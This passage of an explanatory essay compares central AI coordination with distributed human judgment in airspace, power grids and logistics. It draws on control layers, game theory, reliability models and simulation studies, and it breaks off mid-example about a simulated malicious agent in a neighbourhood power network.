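# Central AI coordination versus distributed human judgment in airspace, power grids and logistics

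## How airspace, power grids and logistics are coordinated

Air traffic, electricity and freight all move through networks, and a decision or disruption in one part of a network changes what the other parts can do. When a controller slows arrivals at one airport, aircraft back up into airspace that other controllers manage. When a large power plant fails, the other generators on the grid have to make up the difference. When a container ship docks a day late, trucks and warehouse crews far inland have to wait for its cargo.

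There are two basic ways to coordinate such decisions. A *central coordinator* is one system that uses pooled data to set or recommend decisions for the whole network. *Distributed judgment* means that many people decide, each responsible for one part of the network. AI makes it practical to hand more decisions to a central coordinator. The question is how this helps or harms the network's ability to withstand failures and people's ability to oversee it.

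None of the three sectors relies purely on central or local control. The control theorist Paganini (2023), in *Decentralization/centralization in controlling the Internet and the power grid*, gives the home thermostat as a case where purely local control works. Heating one house hardly affects the next, and a broken thermostat leaves only one house cold. Aircraft and generators affect each other far too much for purely local control. But a single center can't make every decision either, because some are needed before data can reach a control room and an answer can come back. So each sector has slow layers of control over wide areas, with faster layers beneath them for smaller areas.

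### Airspace

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, distinguishes three layers of keeping aircraft apart: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. Part of the strategic layer is design. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones, which separates opposing traffic without anyone having to communicate.

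The rest of the strategic layer is largely *flow management*, which means planning air traffic hours ahead so that demand does not exceed capacity. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this from a Command Center in Virginia. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* lists the center's tools, which include ground stops, which hold departures; ground delay programs, which spread departures over time; reroutes; and minimum spacing between successive aircraft.

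Under the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, the center has the final say on any measure that affects traffic between facilities, while local units can adjust flows inside their own area. The center depends on those units for information about runway closures and radar outages, which they must report by telephone. Nobody at the center talks directly to pilots, according to The Points Guy, a travel news site. The FAA's new AI tool, SMART, works at the center's level as an *advisory system*, meaning its recommendations take effect only after a person accepts them. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) describes how those recommendations pass from a team near Washington to the Command Center and then to controllers.

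The controller of a sector makes the decisions that are needed minutes ahead. A sector is a block of airspace small enough for one person or a small team to handle. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* gives sector sizes from a few cubic miles near the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude. The controller tells each pilot what heading, height and speed to fly. A supervisor decides when to split a busy sector or merge two quiet ones. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, reports that supervisors have no integrated tool for making these decisions. They plan some changes an hour or two ahead and make others within minutes, when a colleague falls ill or the military closes part of the airspace.

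The last layer is a unit on board the aircraft, called TCAS in the United States and ACAS internationally. It works independently of the ground. Suchy (2024), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial*, sets out the sequence:

1. The unit interrogates the transponders of aircraft within about 14 nautical miles and updates its picture every second.
2. If another aircraft could come too close, the crew hears a traffic alert, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. They look out but do not maneuver.
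3. If the threat persists, the unit issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend", 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate over a data link to give compatible instructions.
4. The pilot has five seconds to react. The aim is a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet.

Until the third step, the pilot must obey the controller, as EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* states. From then on, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the aircraft leaves its clearance or the pilot reports the advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from the traffic its maneuver affects. The controller is responsible again after acknowledging that the flight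 is back on its clearance or issuing a new one. The controller may not know about the advisory until the pilot reports it.

Pilots follow the collision-avoidance unit over the controller, who has the wider view, because the unit measures the distance to the other aircraft directly and there is no time left for a conversation. Following an advisory only partly is dangerous. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was being prepared when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, described five events in which a poor response to an advisory had reduced safety and two in which an accurate response had greatly improved it.

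Together, the layers have a very good record. Jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, yet Katz and colleagues estimate that the risk of a mid-air collision fell roughly a hundredfold, to about one per 650 million flight hours. They call TCAS an important contributor, but radar, transponders and procedures improved over the same decades, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the gain came from any one layer.

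### Power grids

A power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, with almost nothing in between to absorb a mismatch. Three quantities matter:

- *Frequency* is the speed at which all the generators on a grid turn together, normally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America. It falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply and rises when they draw less.
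- *Voltage* is the electrical pressure that pushes current through the lines, and it varies from place to place.
- *Reactive power* flows back and forth between generators and equipment such as motors without doing net work; the grid needs it to hold voltage steady, and it travels badly over long distances, so it has to come from nearby.

A large generator fails somewhere on a big grid every day, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which oversees reliability on the North American grid. When one fails, the grid's frequency falls. The remaining generators are heavy and spinning, and they give up some of their stored energy, which slows the fall. Within the first few seconds, their *governors* respond. A governor is a speed control on a single generator, much like cruise control in a car. It raises output when it senses a lower frequency, without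 needing a message from anyone. Because frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, a governor can detect a shortage hundreds of miles away, but it can't detect which lines are close to their limits.

Relays are faster still. A protection relay monitors one line or machine and disconnects it in a fraction of a second if the current or voltage crosses a preset limit. Other relays cut off preselected groups of customers if frequency drops too far, to keep the rest of the grid running. Disconnecting a line protects that line but pushes its power onto the neighboring ones. If those overload in turn, the result is a *cascade*, in which each failure overloads or disconnects the next part of the grid.

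Governors stop the fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60. That job goes to what NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) calls a centralized control system, in the control room of a *balancing authority*, the organization that matches supply and demand in one area. Its computers collect measurements every two to six seconds and calculate the area control error (ACE). Apart from small corrections, the formula is:

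ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Interchange is the power flowing out to neighboring areas, with inflows counted as negative. B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets the area's share of responsibility for supporting frequency. In NERC's worked example, an area with a B of −50 has arranged to buy 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, and frequency is 60.01 Hz. Its ACE is −10 − (−5), or −5 megawatts, so it should generate 5 megawatts more, even though the grid as a whole has slightly too much power. The software signals power plants to raise or lower output, and the correction takes one to ten minutes. The layer above this is *dispatch*, which sets how much each plant produces in the next minutes or hours.

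Whether this counts as central control depends on the scale. A balancing authority is the central controller for the power plants in its area, but only Texas and Quebec have a single balancing authority for their whole grid. The large eastern and western grids have many, each correcting its own error, while *reliability coordinators* oversee the wider area.

People mostly make the slower decisions. Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers who work out remedies by hand and check them in simulation before acting. They can switch lines, shift generation between plants, use batteries or limit consumption. Every remedy has a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. If a line will overheat in twelve minutes and a plant needs eight to change its output, the engineer has four minutes to decide whether to use that plant.

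### Logistics

Logistics has no equivalent of the Command Center or the balancing authority. Each carrier, retailer and port plans its own part, often with software that is highly centralized within the company. A delivery company's system assigns loads to trucks and orders their stops. Warehouse software sends robots to shelves and controls which one gives way at a crossing. A port's planning system assigns berths to ships and places to containers.

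Then people adapt the plan. A driver finds a road closed and calls the dispatcher, who moves two stops to another truck. Port staff work around a broken crane. On the railways, which carry freight as well as passengers, Mussi and colleagues describe control-center staff changing a train's speed, path or platform, often within minutes. They note that these local fixes can disturb traffic across the network. In logistics too, the fastest responses are local, as when a driver brakes or a warehouse robot's obstacle sensor stops it because someone has stepped in front.

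Logistics differs from airspace and power grids because most things in it can wait. A truck can park and a pallet can sit in a shed, while an aircraft has to land and a grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment. So most logistics failures cost only money. They endanger people when the delay outlasts the stock at the receiving end and nothing can replace the missing goods. A pharmacy with a month's supply of a common antibiotic can cope with a week's delay, but a hospital waiting for blood platelets, which keep for only days, may not. Late diesel is dangerous when a hospital is running on its backup generator, and a blackout may have shut the fuel pumps too. Failures in food delivery endanger people mainly where one route supplies a whole town or island, or where refrigeration fails and spoiled food is delivered anyway.

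### Robustness, oversight and the questions to ask

*Robustness* is how much safety and how much service a network keeps when something fails or something unexpected happens. Safety and service need to be assessed separately because a network can often protect one by giving up the other. On November 13, 2026, after communications and radar data became unreliable, the FAA halted departures across the United States for more than four hours, with over 3,500 aircraft already in the air. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement were exempt. The FAA gave up most of its service to protect safety, but exempted flights that could be dangerous to ground. Grid operators have less room to trade service for safety, because cutting off a district may save the grid but endanger someone there who depends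 on an electric ventilator.

A network's *fallback capacity* is the share of normal traffic or load it can still handle when the main system is off. Without any fallback, the main system is a *single point of failure*, a component whose loss alone stops the whole service. A backup can still fail along with the main system if something affects both, such as a faulty update installed on each. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

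*Oversight* is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Acting in time is the hard part. Nobody can overrule a protection relay as it trips, so people oversee it beforehand, when they choose its settings, and afterwards, when they study what it did. TCAS is formally advisory, but a pilot has five seconds to comply and is legally required to do so. A flow manager considering a reroute for this afternoon, by contrast, can ask a colleague or refuse. The label "advisory" is therefore a poor guide to how much control people have over a system. Mussi and colleagues treat the feasibility of human oversight of AI in these control rooms as an open question, even as regulations increasingly require it.

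Five questions help compare arrangements: who decides, over how large an area, how fast, what the fallback is, and who can overrule the decision with enough time and information to do so. With TCAS, the pilot decides within seconds, on the unit's advice, how to avoid a few nearby aircraft. If the unit fails, the pilot can still rely on the controller and on looking out for other aircraft. While an advisory is in force, nobody on the ground can overrule it. The table arranges the layers by the area they cover and the time they have to act.

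| Layer | Who or what decides | Area covered | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Command Center staff | National airspace | Hours |
| Sector control | Controller | One sector | Minutes |
| Collision avoidance | Pilot, on the unit's advice | Aircraft within about 14 nautical miles | 15–35 seconds |
| Dispatch | Control-room staff and software | One balancing area | Minutes to hours |
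| Automatic correction of output | Control-room software | One balancing area | 1–10 minutes |
| Governor | Device on the generator | One generator | Seconds |
| Protection relay | Device on the equipment | One line or machine | Fractions of a second |
| Logistics plan | Company planners and software | One company's network | Hours to days |
| Logistics adjustment | Dispatchers, drivers, port staff | One route, yard or terminal | Minutes to hours |
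| Emergency stop | Driver or robot's sensor | One vehicle | Seconds or less |

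## What theory says about central control and its failures

### The gain from coordinating

Suppose two neighboring areas, A and B, each need 100 megawatts (MW) of power. A's plants can make up to 150 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour. B can also supply itself, but its power costs $50 per megawatt-hour. If each area supplies only itself, the two together pay 100 × 20 + 100 × 50, or $7,000 an hour. A central coordinator would run A's plants at full output and send the spare 50 MW to B, reducing the bill to 150 × 20 + 50 × 50, or $5,500 an hour. If the line between the areas can carry only 30 MW, A makes 130 MW, B makes 70 MW, and the bill is $6,100 an hour.

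The saving makes B dependent on the line. A fault there affected no one when the areas supplied themselves, but with 50 MW flowing, it immediately removes half of B's supply. Relays then cut off customers in B unless it has 50 MW of its own plants ready to take over. If keeping those plants ready costs $30 or more per MW per hour, it cancels the whole $1,500 saving.

B could skip that expense and accept the risk. If its plants need ten minutes to start, each line fault leaves about 8 megawatt-hours undelivered. If the harm is $10,000 per megawatt-hour (another invented figure), one fault cancels about 56 hours of savings. With one fault a year, coordination still saves far more than it loses on average. But everyone in both areas shares the savings, while the harm falls on whoever in B most needs electricity during those ten minutes.

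None of this requires a central coordinator. B could offer A $35 per megawatt-hour, and each area would be $750 an hour better off. Bargaining gets harder with dozens of areas, because electricity spreads over every available path. A sale from A to B also loads lines in area C, whose engineers had no part in the deal and may have to reduce output from their own plants to make room.

### The price of anarchy

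The *price of anarchy* measures the loss when people ignore how their choices affect others. It is the total cost when everyone does what is best for themselves, divided by the lowest total cost that perfect coordination could achieve. A value of 1 means nothing is lost. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) works out how large this ratio can get when drivers choose their own routes.

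In Braess's paradox, a well-known example, drivers have two routes from start to finish. Each route has a narrow road, which takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of all drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes one hour. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and every trip takes an hour and a half. Then someone builds an instant shortcut that lets drivers take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so everyone takes both, and every trip now takes two hours. No driver can save time by switching back. A coordinator would keep the shortcut empty and the trips at an hour and a half. The ratio of the two trip times, called the price of anarchy, is 2 ÷ 1.5, or 4/3.

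Roughgarden and Tardos proved that when delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic, selfish drivers spend at most 4/3 as much total time travelling as they would under perfect coordination. The formulas in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) give higher worst-case ratios for steeper delays, about 1.6 when delay rises with the square of traffic and 1.9 when it rises with the cube. When delay rises towards infinity as traffic nears a road's fixed capacity, the ratio has no upper limit. A runway or an airspace sector on a busy afternoon looks more like that last case. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that even then, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than perfectly coordinated drivers would with twice as much traffic.

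Typical losses are much smaller than the worst ones. *The Price of Cognition and Replicator Equations in Parallel Neural Networks* (2024) cites theoretical work in which the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both light and heavy traffic, provided that delays follow polynomial formulas, which have no hard capacity limit. In light traffic, drivers barely slow each other down, and when every road is jammed, there are no better routes to send them on. In an example with shared computer servers, *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (2026) finds that selfish choices raise the total cost by only about 0.4%.

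Airspace may be closer to these mild cases than its hard capacity limits suggest. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (Im, Delahaye and colleagues, 2025) used a month of European flight data to test a scheme in which each sector shifts departure times to relieve its own congestion. With only minimal cooperation between sectors, the scheme performed nearly as well as a central optimizer and better than a central first-come, first-served rule.

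A coordinator that controls only part of the traffic may achieve nothing. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (2024) derives a condition under which a coordinated fleet has no effect on total delay until it reaches a minimum share of traffic. If a delivery company keeps its vans off a crowded road, other drivers take the space. This limit matters most in logistics, where no single company controls the roads or the ports.

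Drivers could also reach the coordinator's result by themselves. Roughgarden and Tardos restate an older finding that drivers will choose the best overall routes if each is charged, for example through a toll, for the delay they add for everyone else. Someone still has to set the toll correctly, though, and the drivers in these models already know the delay on every road. In a real network, getting such information is much of the difficulty.

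### Who has the knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued that no central planner could collect the knowledge needed to plan an economy. Much of that knowledge is about particular times and places, for example which machine is idle this morning or which steamer is leaving half empty. A central office works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

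Hayek recognized that the man on the spot doesn't know what is happening elsewhere, and argued that prices make up for this. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and people all over the world use less tin, though hardly any of them know why. He also thought the whole problem comes from change. If a plan could stay fixed for years, drawing it up centrally would be far easier.

His argument is fairly weak for the physical state of a power grid, which control rooms already measure often. Frequency even works somewhat like a price, because governors can respond to a shortage without information about its location or cause.

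His argument is stronger about what people need. *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2013) recounts how air traffic planners moved away from schedules in which the FAA decided which flights most needed to go first, because they had realized that airlines were the best judges of efficiency. A twenty-minute delay may hardly matter to one flight but strand forty connecting passengers on another, a difference radar can't show.

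Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns know-how that people could never write down into data that a company can copy and move, and it lets a central office process much more information. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but sales data and machine learning can reverse that advantage.

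Their model compares a headquarters that owns all the assets with local managers who own their own. Two numbers drive the result. The first, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs the assets together. The second, α, is the share of the effort's value that the manager could get without headquarters. With N managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of them, central ownership is sure to produce more when

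λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With 20 managers and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle only 10 of them. If AI lets headquarters handle all 20, a λ of 1.2 is enough.

The result is about the incentive to invest effort, which is a different problem from deciding which aircraft lands first. More importantly, headquarters never breaks down in this model. The early evidence in the chapter doesn't cover breakdowns either. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields had a central computer system that prescribed when each store should mix dough and call in extra staff. Walmart's central managers came to choose what every store stocked. These cases show that companies can centralize such decisions and may profit from it, but not what happens to the stores when the system is down.

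Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give conditions that favor keeping decisions local. Most of them apply to airspace, grids and logistics:

- **Perception on the spot.** People may notice things that no sensor records, such as doubt in a pilot's voice.
- **Rare cases.** Machine learning does best on common situations. Experienced people may do better on unusual ones, and many emergencies are unusual.
- **Speed.** Some actions, such as a protection relay's, can't wait for an answer from the center.
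- **Unforeseen situations.** No contract or plan covers everything, so whoever is present needs the authority to act when the plan runs out.
- **Turbulence.** In periods of rapid change or uncertainty, quick reactions to local information are worth more.
- **Law and preference.** Licensing rules may require a human pilot or engineer, and the public may want one anyway.

They expect AI to erode several of these advantages as it improves. The advantage that comes from limits on speed will erode least, because greater intelligence can't make a signal travel faster than light.

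In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb points out that AI could also pass knowledge the other way, from headquarters to local people. A restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large chain does. By the same logic, a sector controller could see how a reroute would affect traffic three sectors away, which is now mostly a flow manager's job. AI would then improve distributed judgment, and the case for moving decisions to the center would be weaker than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest.

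Some people in the AI industry think Hayek was right. The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as saying that central planning fails, however intelligent the planner, because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting". That description surely fits the knowledge used at a loading dock better than the knowledge used to run a transmission line.

MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who learn for their own purposes also add to shared knowledge. In the model, AI that acts for people gives them less reason to learn, and in the extreme case useful shared knowledge slowly disappears. A central coordinator trained on controllers' past decisions could have this problem, because once it takes over, controllers make fewer decisions for it to learn from.

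### When the center fails

The obvious protection against a failing center is a backup. Engineers use the *beta-factor model* to estimate how much common-cause failures weaken it. Let q be the chance that one unit fails when needed, and b the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting both units. Then

chance that both fail = ((1 − b) × q)² + b × q

Two identical units can both fail by coincidence or from a shared cause. If each unit has a 1% chance of failing (q = 0.01) and the units are fully independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If 10% of each unit's failures come from shared causes (b = 0.1), the chance that both fail is 0.000081 from coincidence plus 0.001 from shared causes, or about 11 times as high. Because nearly all of the risk comes from shared causes, a third identical unit would lower it by only about 7%, while cutting b to 0.01 would lower it by about 80%.

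In August 2023, a single flight plan shut down both the UK's main flight-planning computer and its backup. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that redundancy protects against random breakdowns but does little about design errors. Redundancy can also make people overconfident. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, managers were reassured by a second rubber seal behind the first, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail too.

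A person who checks an AI system's plans is a kind of backup too, and the same formula applies. If the person sees only the data and forecasts the AI system used, many errors will get past both. If b is 0.5, the pair is only about twice as reliable as one unit alone.

A network of 20 regions could rely on distributed judgment, with one person running each region, or on one center that runs them all. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, and the center also has a 1% chance of failing, which takes down all 20 regions. Both arrangements average 0.2 failed regions a day. But with 20 people, at least one region fails on 18% of days, usually only one, while the center fails on 1% of days.

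Which is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of regions that fail together. Harm can simply add up, or it can grow with the square of that number, for example when all the failed regions need the same repair crews and each waits longer as more regions fail. Ten failed regions then do 100 times as much harm as one. On that assumption, the 20 people cause an average harm of 0.238 a day, and the center causes 0.01 × 20², or 4. The center would have to fail about one-seventeenth as often to cause the same average harm as the 20 people.

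That figure assumes that people fail independently, which is optimistic. They train at the same schools, use the same software and face the same storms, so they are likely to have *correlated errors*, which occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose the correlation between any two regions is 0.2. When one region fails, the chance that a particular other region fails on the same day is about 21% instead of 1%. Average harm from the 20 people rises to 0.99, and the center needs to be only about 4 times as reliable. At a correlation of 1, all 20 regions would fail together, as they do when the center fails.

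| How harm grows | Average harm, 20 people | Average harm, one center | The center breaks even if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure does the same harm, however many regions fail | 0.18 | 0.01 | 18 times less reliable |
| In proportion to the number of failed regions | 0.2 | 0.2 | Equally reliable |
| With the square, people correlated at 0.2 | 0.99 | 4 | 4 times as reliable |
| With the square, people independent | 0.238 | 4 | 17 times as reliable |
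| No harm until four regions fail together, people independent | 0.00004 | 0.01 | About 235 times as reliable |

The last row represents a network whose regions can cover for up to three failed neighbors. Across the rows, the minimum standard for the center ranges from much worse than the people to hundreds of times better. The rows differ only in how harm grows as more regions fail and in how independent the people are of one another.

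The three sectors probably belong in different rows. The harm from late parcels is mostly additive, so a logistics company can reasonably accept a center about as reliable as its dispatchers. Grids and airspace are closer to the lower rows, because a blacked-out area restarts faster with help from neighbors that still have power, and an aircraft can divert if the next region is still open.

The example also shows a risk of giving every region the same AI adviser. Each of the 20 people in the network still has the authority to refuse its advice, but if they usually accept it, their errors become correlated and the network loses much of its protection. The network can then fail like a central one even though nobody decided to centralize it.

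Oversight can make up some of the difference. A center that errs 1% of the time would match 20 independent people if its overseers caught about 94% of its errors before they took effect. If the people's errors were correlated at 0.2, catching 75% would be enough. Overseers would find either rate hard to reach when decisions take hours, and they would have no realistic chance of reaching it when decisions take seconds.

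### Can a network be central and local at once?

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow summarizes his theory of how small failures combine, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong there at once. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together they produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought certain systems were bound to have them, however rarely.

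Those systems are *complex*, meaning their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot directly observe. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning there is little slack or time, so a failure in one part quickly spreads to others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can teach an absent professor's class. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are easy to understand.

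A system that is both tightly coupled and complex creates a dilemma about who should decide. Tight coupling favors central decisions, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity produces odd combinations of small faults that only the people close to the equipment can make sense of, so decisions also need to be local. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both at once, and he found that risky systems were usually too centralized.

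Perrow's *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999) proposes splitting such systems into units joined by monitored links and accepting the inefficiency. In the dispatch example, this could mean sending only 30 MW over a line that can carry 50. The two areas would give up $600 an hour, but B would lose 30 MW instead of 50 if the line failed.

The *Reason* magazine essay *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA* gives the example of an AI system that allocates supply-chain resources solely to maximize output. It would keep no reserve stocks, because they cost money, and the chain would then falter under stress. This is a fair warning, but the fault lies in the system's goal. Grid operators already require their dispatch software to hold reserves, and a logistics company could require its software to keep reserve stocks.

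Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others thought Perrow too pessimistic. They studied *high-reliability organizations*, which run hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. Their cases included aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and power grid management. In their account, these organizations can be both central and local. A chain of command handles routine operations, but in a crisis whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

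The researchers credited this to habits such as watching for small failures, distrusting simple explanations and deferring to expertise. Grid engineers have taken up the idea. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* lists the same habits as the traits of a good utility, but also notes that a utility's operators may face 1,000 alarms an hour.

Leveson and colleagues criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow put whole industries into his categories, and some that he rated as dangerous, such as commercial aviation, have very few accidents. The high-reliability researchers picked organizations with good records and then assumed that their habits explained the records. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors with controlled handoffs and keeping aircraft far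 enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes in time.

The sailor's authority also depends on having empty sky around the ship. The sailor can only call off a landing, which is nearly always safe in those conditions but can be dangerous at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues mention near misses in which a pilot broke off a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor any single controller had the information to prevent this, so the airport's traffic had to be designed as a whole to avoid it.

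The most useful idea in this debate for anyone planning to add AI is that coupling is a choice. A central coordinator that predicts traffic more accurately could leave the spacing between aircraft unchanged and give controllers more warning, or it could pack aircraft closer together and use up the slack that local judgment relies on. An airline under pressure to cut delays will want the closer spacing.

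Airspace partly avoids Perrow's dilemma because its layers of control divide decisions by time. Pilots can make the final decision because they can usually climb or descend safely without knowing what is happening in the rest of the network. Power grids have fewer safe local actions, since even disconnecting an overloaded line can start a cascade of failures.

### What these models leave out

In the beta-factor model and the 20-region example, a unit either works or fails. But Leveson and colleagues point out that many accidents in complex systems happen when every part works as intended. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief signal, as its engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, as its specification required, and the lander crashed. A more reliable leg or a backup computer with the same software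 would not have prevented the crash.

In the models, all failures are also equally easy to notice. In practice, people can see when a center goes silent and start their fallback procedures, but if it sends out a plausible plan that is wrong, they may not notice until the plan has taken effect.

The 20-region example understates the harm from local control because it leaves out cascades. If each local failure also brought down one neighboring region, average harm under the square rule would roughly quadruple. The center would then have to be about 4 times as reliable, instead of 17 times, even if people failed fully independently of one another.

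Finally, the models hold people's abilities constant. The 1% failure rate describes someone who runs a region every day. After five years of only approving a center's plans, the same person might fail far more often when the center goes down.

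## Simulations that compare central and local control

In a simulation, researchers can test a central controller and a set of local controllers with the same traffic on the same network and measure how well each performs. They can also cause failures deliberately, which would be too dangerous in a working airspace or grid. Nearly all the local controllers in these studies are algorithms, so the results are better evidence about the effects of dividing up decisions than about distributed human judgment.

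Researchers often use shared test environments. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) names Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. At each step, a controller receives the state of the network and chooses an action, and the environment then calculates the next state and a score. To compare central with local control, researchers vary how much of the network each controller can see and command.

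### Keeping aircraft apart

The trade-off is easiest to see with very few aircraft. In *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility*, Romani de Oliveira, Pinto Neto and colleagues (2021) simulated three or four aircraft on a flat grid of triangles and compared three methods of resolving their conflicts. In the first, a central optimizer planned all the routes at once, from start to finish. In the second, aircraft with a fixed order of priority agreed on each next step with their neighbors. In the third, the aircraft did not communicate and only followed right-of-way rules.

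The rules always keep two aircraft apart. With three, the aircraft sometimes dodged each other in an endless loop, which the researchers counted as running out of fuel. With four, they sometimes came closer than the minimum separation. The optimizer and the negotiated scheme had neither problem in 13,840 arrangements of three aircraft and 122,415 of four. The optimizer found the shortest routes but needed by far the most computing time, which is why the researchers stopped at four aircraft. Real air traffic software limits the computation by planning a limited period at a time and recalculating, so something else has to handle conflicts that arise between calculations.

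*Metropolis II* (Veytia, Badea and colleagues, 2022) worked on a much larger scale, using BlueSky to simulate between 1,660 and 8,290 drones per scenario over an area of Vienna 8 kilometers wide. Many of the drones were delivering parcels or food, so the study is also relevant to logistics, although it tests how drones keep apart and not which drone should carry which parcel.

The central system planned every flight before takeoff. It spread the drones over 16 altitude layers and delayed any departure that would still cause a conflict. Once in the air, each drone followed its plan. Under local control, nobody separated the flights in advance. A drone changed its speed or height when it predicted it would come too close to another within ten seconds.

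In the densest traffic, the locally controlled drones had roughly ten times as many predicted conflicts as the centrally planned ones. But they resolved most of these conflicts, and drones actually came too close about as often under both systems. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, records the project's conclusion that central planning was no safer even without wind or other random disturbances. Average delays were similarly low, and local control spread them most evenly.

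Under central planning, winds of 1 and 3 knots added very few close encounters, but a 5-knot wind added more, presumably because drones no longer kept to their timed plans. Under local control, the strength of the wind made little difference. The researchers also added up to 100 drones that ignored all traffic rules, and these harmed both systems about equally.

This was a fairly weak version of central control, because the center could not correct a flight after takeoff. An older NASA comparison did allow corrections. *Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen* (Wing, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) describes how two laboratories ran the same traffic at 1.5 and 2 times the normal density. In one, ground software resolved most conflicts automatically, and air traffic controllers handled the exceptions. In the other, pilots kept their own aircraft separated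 by choosing among routes that onboard software suggested.

The researchers found no substantial difference between ground control and self-separation where they could compare the results. On average, both systems resolved conflicts more than five minutes before aircraft would have come too close, but both also detected some conflicts too late. In the longer runs, 95% of aircraft were within 21 seconds of their scheduled arrival under ground control and within 9 seconds under self-separation.

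The gap was larger in shorter runs in which aircraft received new arrival times partway through. In one set of these runs, 48 of 120 aircraft under ground control were still on course to arrive more than two minutes early, because the controllers ran out of time to adjust them all. Under pilot control, each pilot had only one aircraft to adjust, and the average error was about 21 seconds. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the short length of the runs, since controllers sensibly left the most distant aircraft until last.

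Newer studies often use machine learning to train local controllers, but many compare only one local method with another. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) simulates air taxis near San Francisco, with eight routes merging into one corridor. According to the paper, this could happen if central traffic control failed while the airspace was crowded. Its proposed method had the shortest average travel time and the fewest near-collisions of the methods tested. This result is useful for designing a fallback, but it doesn't show how much traffic the air taxis could handle compared with a working control center.

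### A malicious unit in a power network

A hacked unit in a power network can keep sending messages that look normal but contain false numbers. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) simulates this in a neighborhood with wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households. Software agents manage the equipment and exchange messages to agree on a plan that makes the best use of the neighborhood's own power. At time step 20, one agent starts sending false power values. A monitoring program looks for abnormal behavior, and from step 36 a controller acts on its findings.

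A central controller can contact every agent, so its response is direct:

1. It draws up a new communication network that leaves out the malicious agent.
2. It sends the new network to all the other agents, which stop dealing with the malicious one.
3. It gives the malicious agent's task to another agent, along with the necessary data. If the task was running a solar panel, the other agent takes over the panel.

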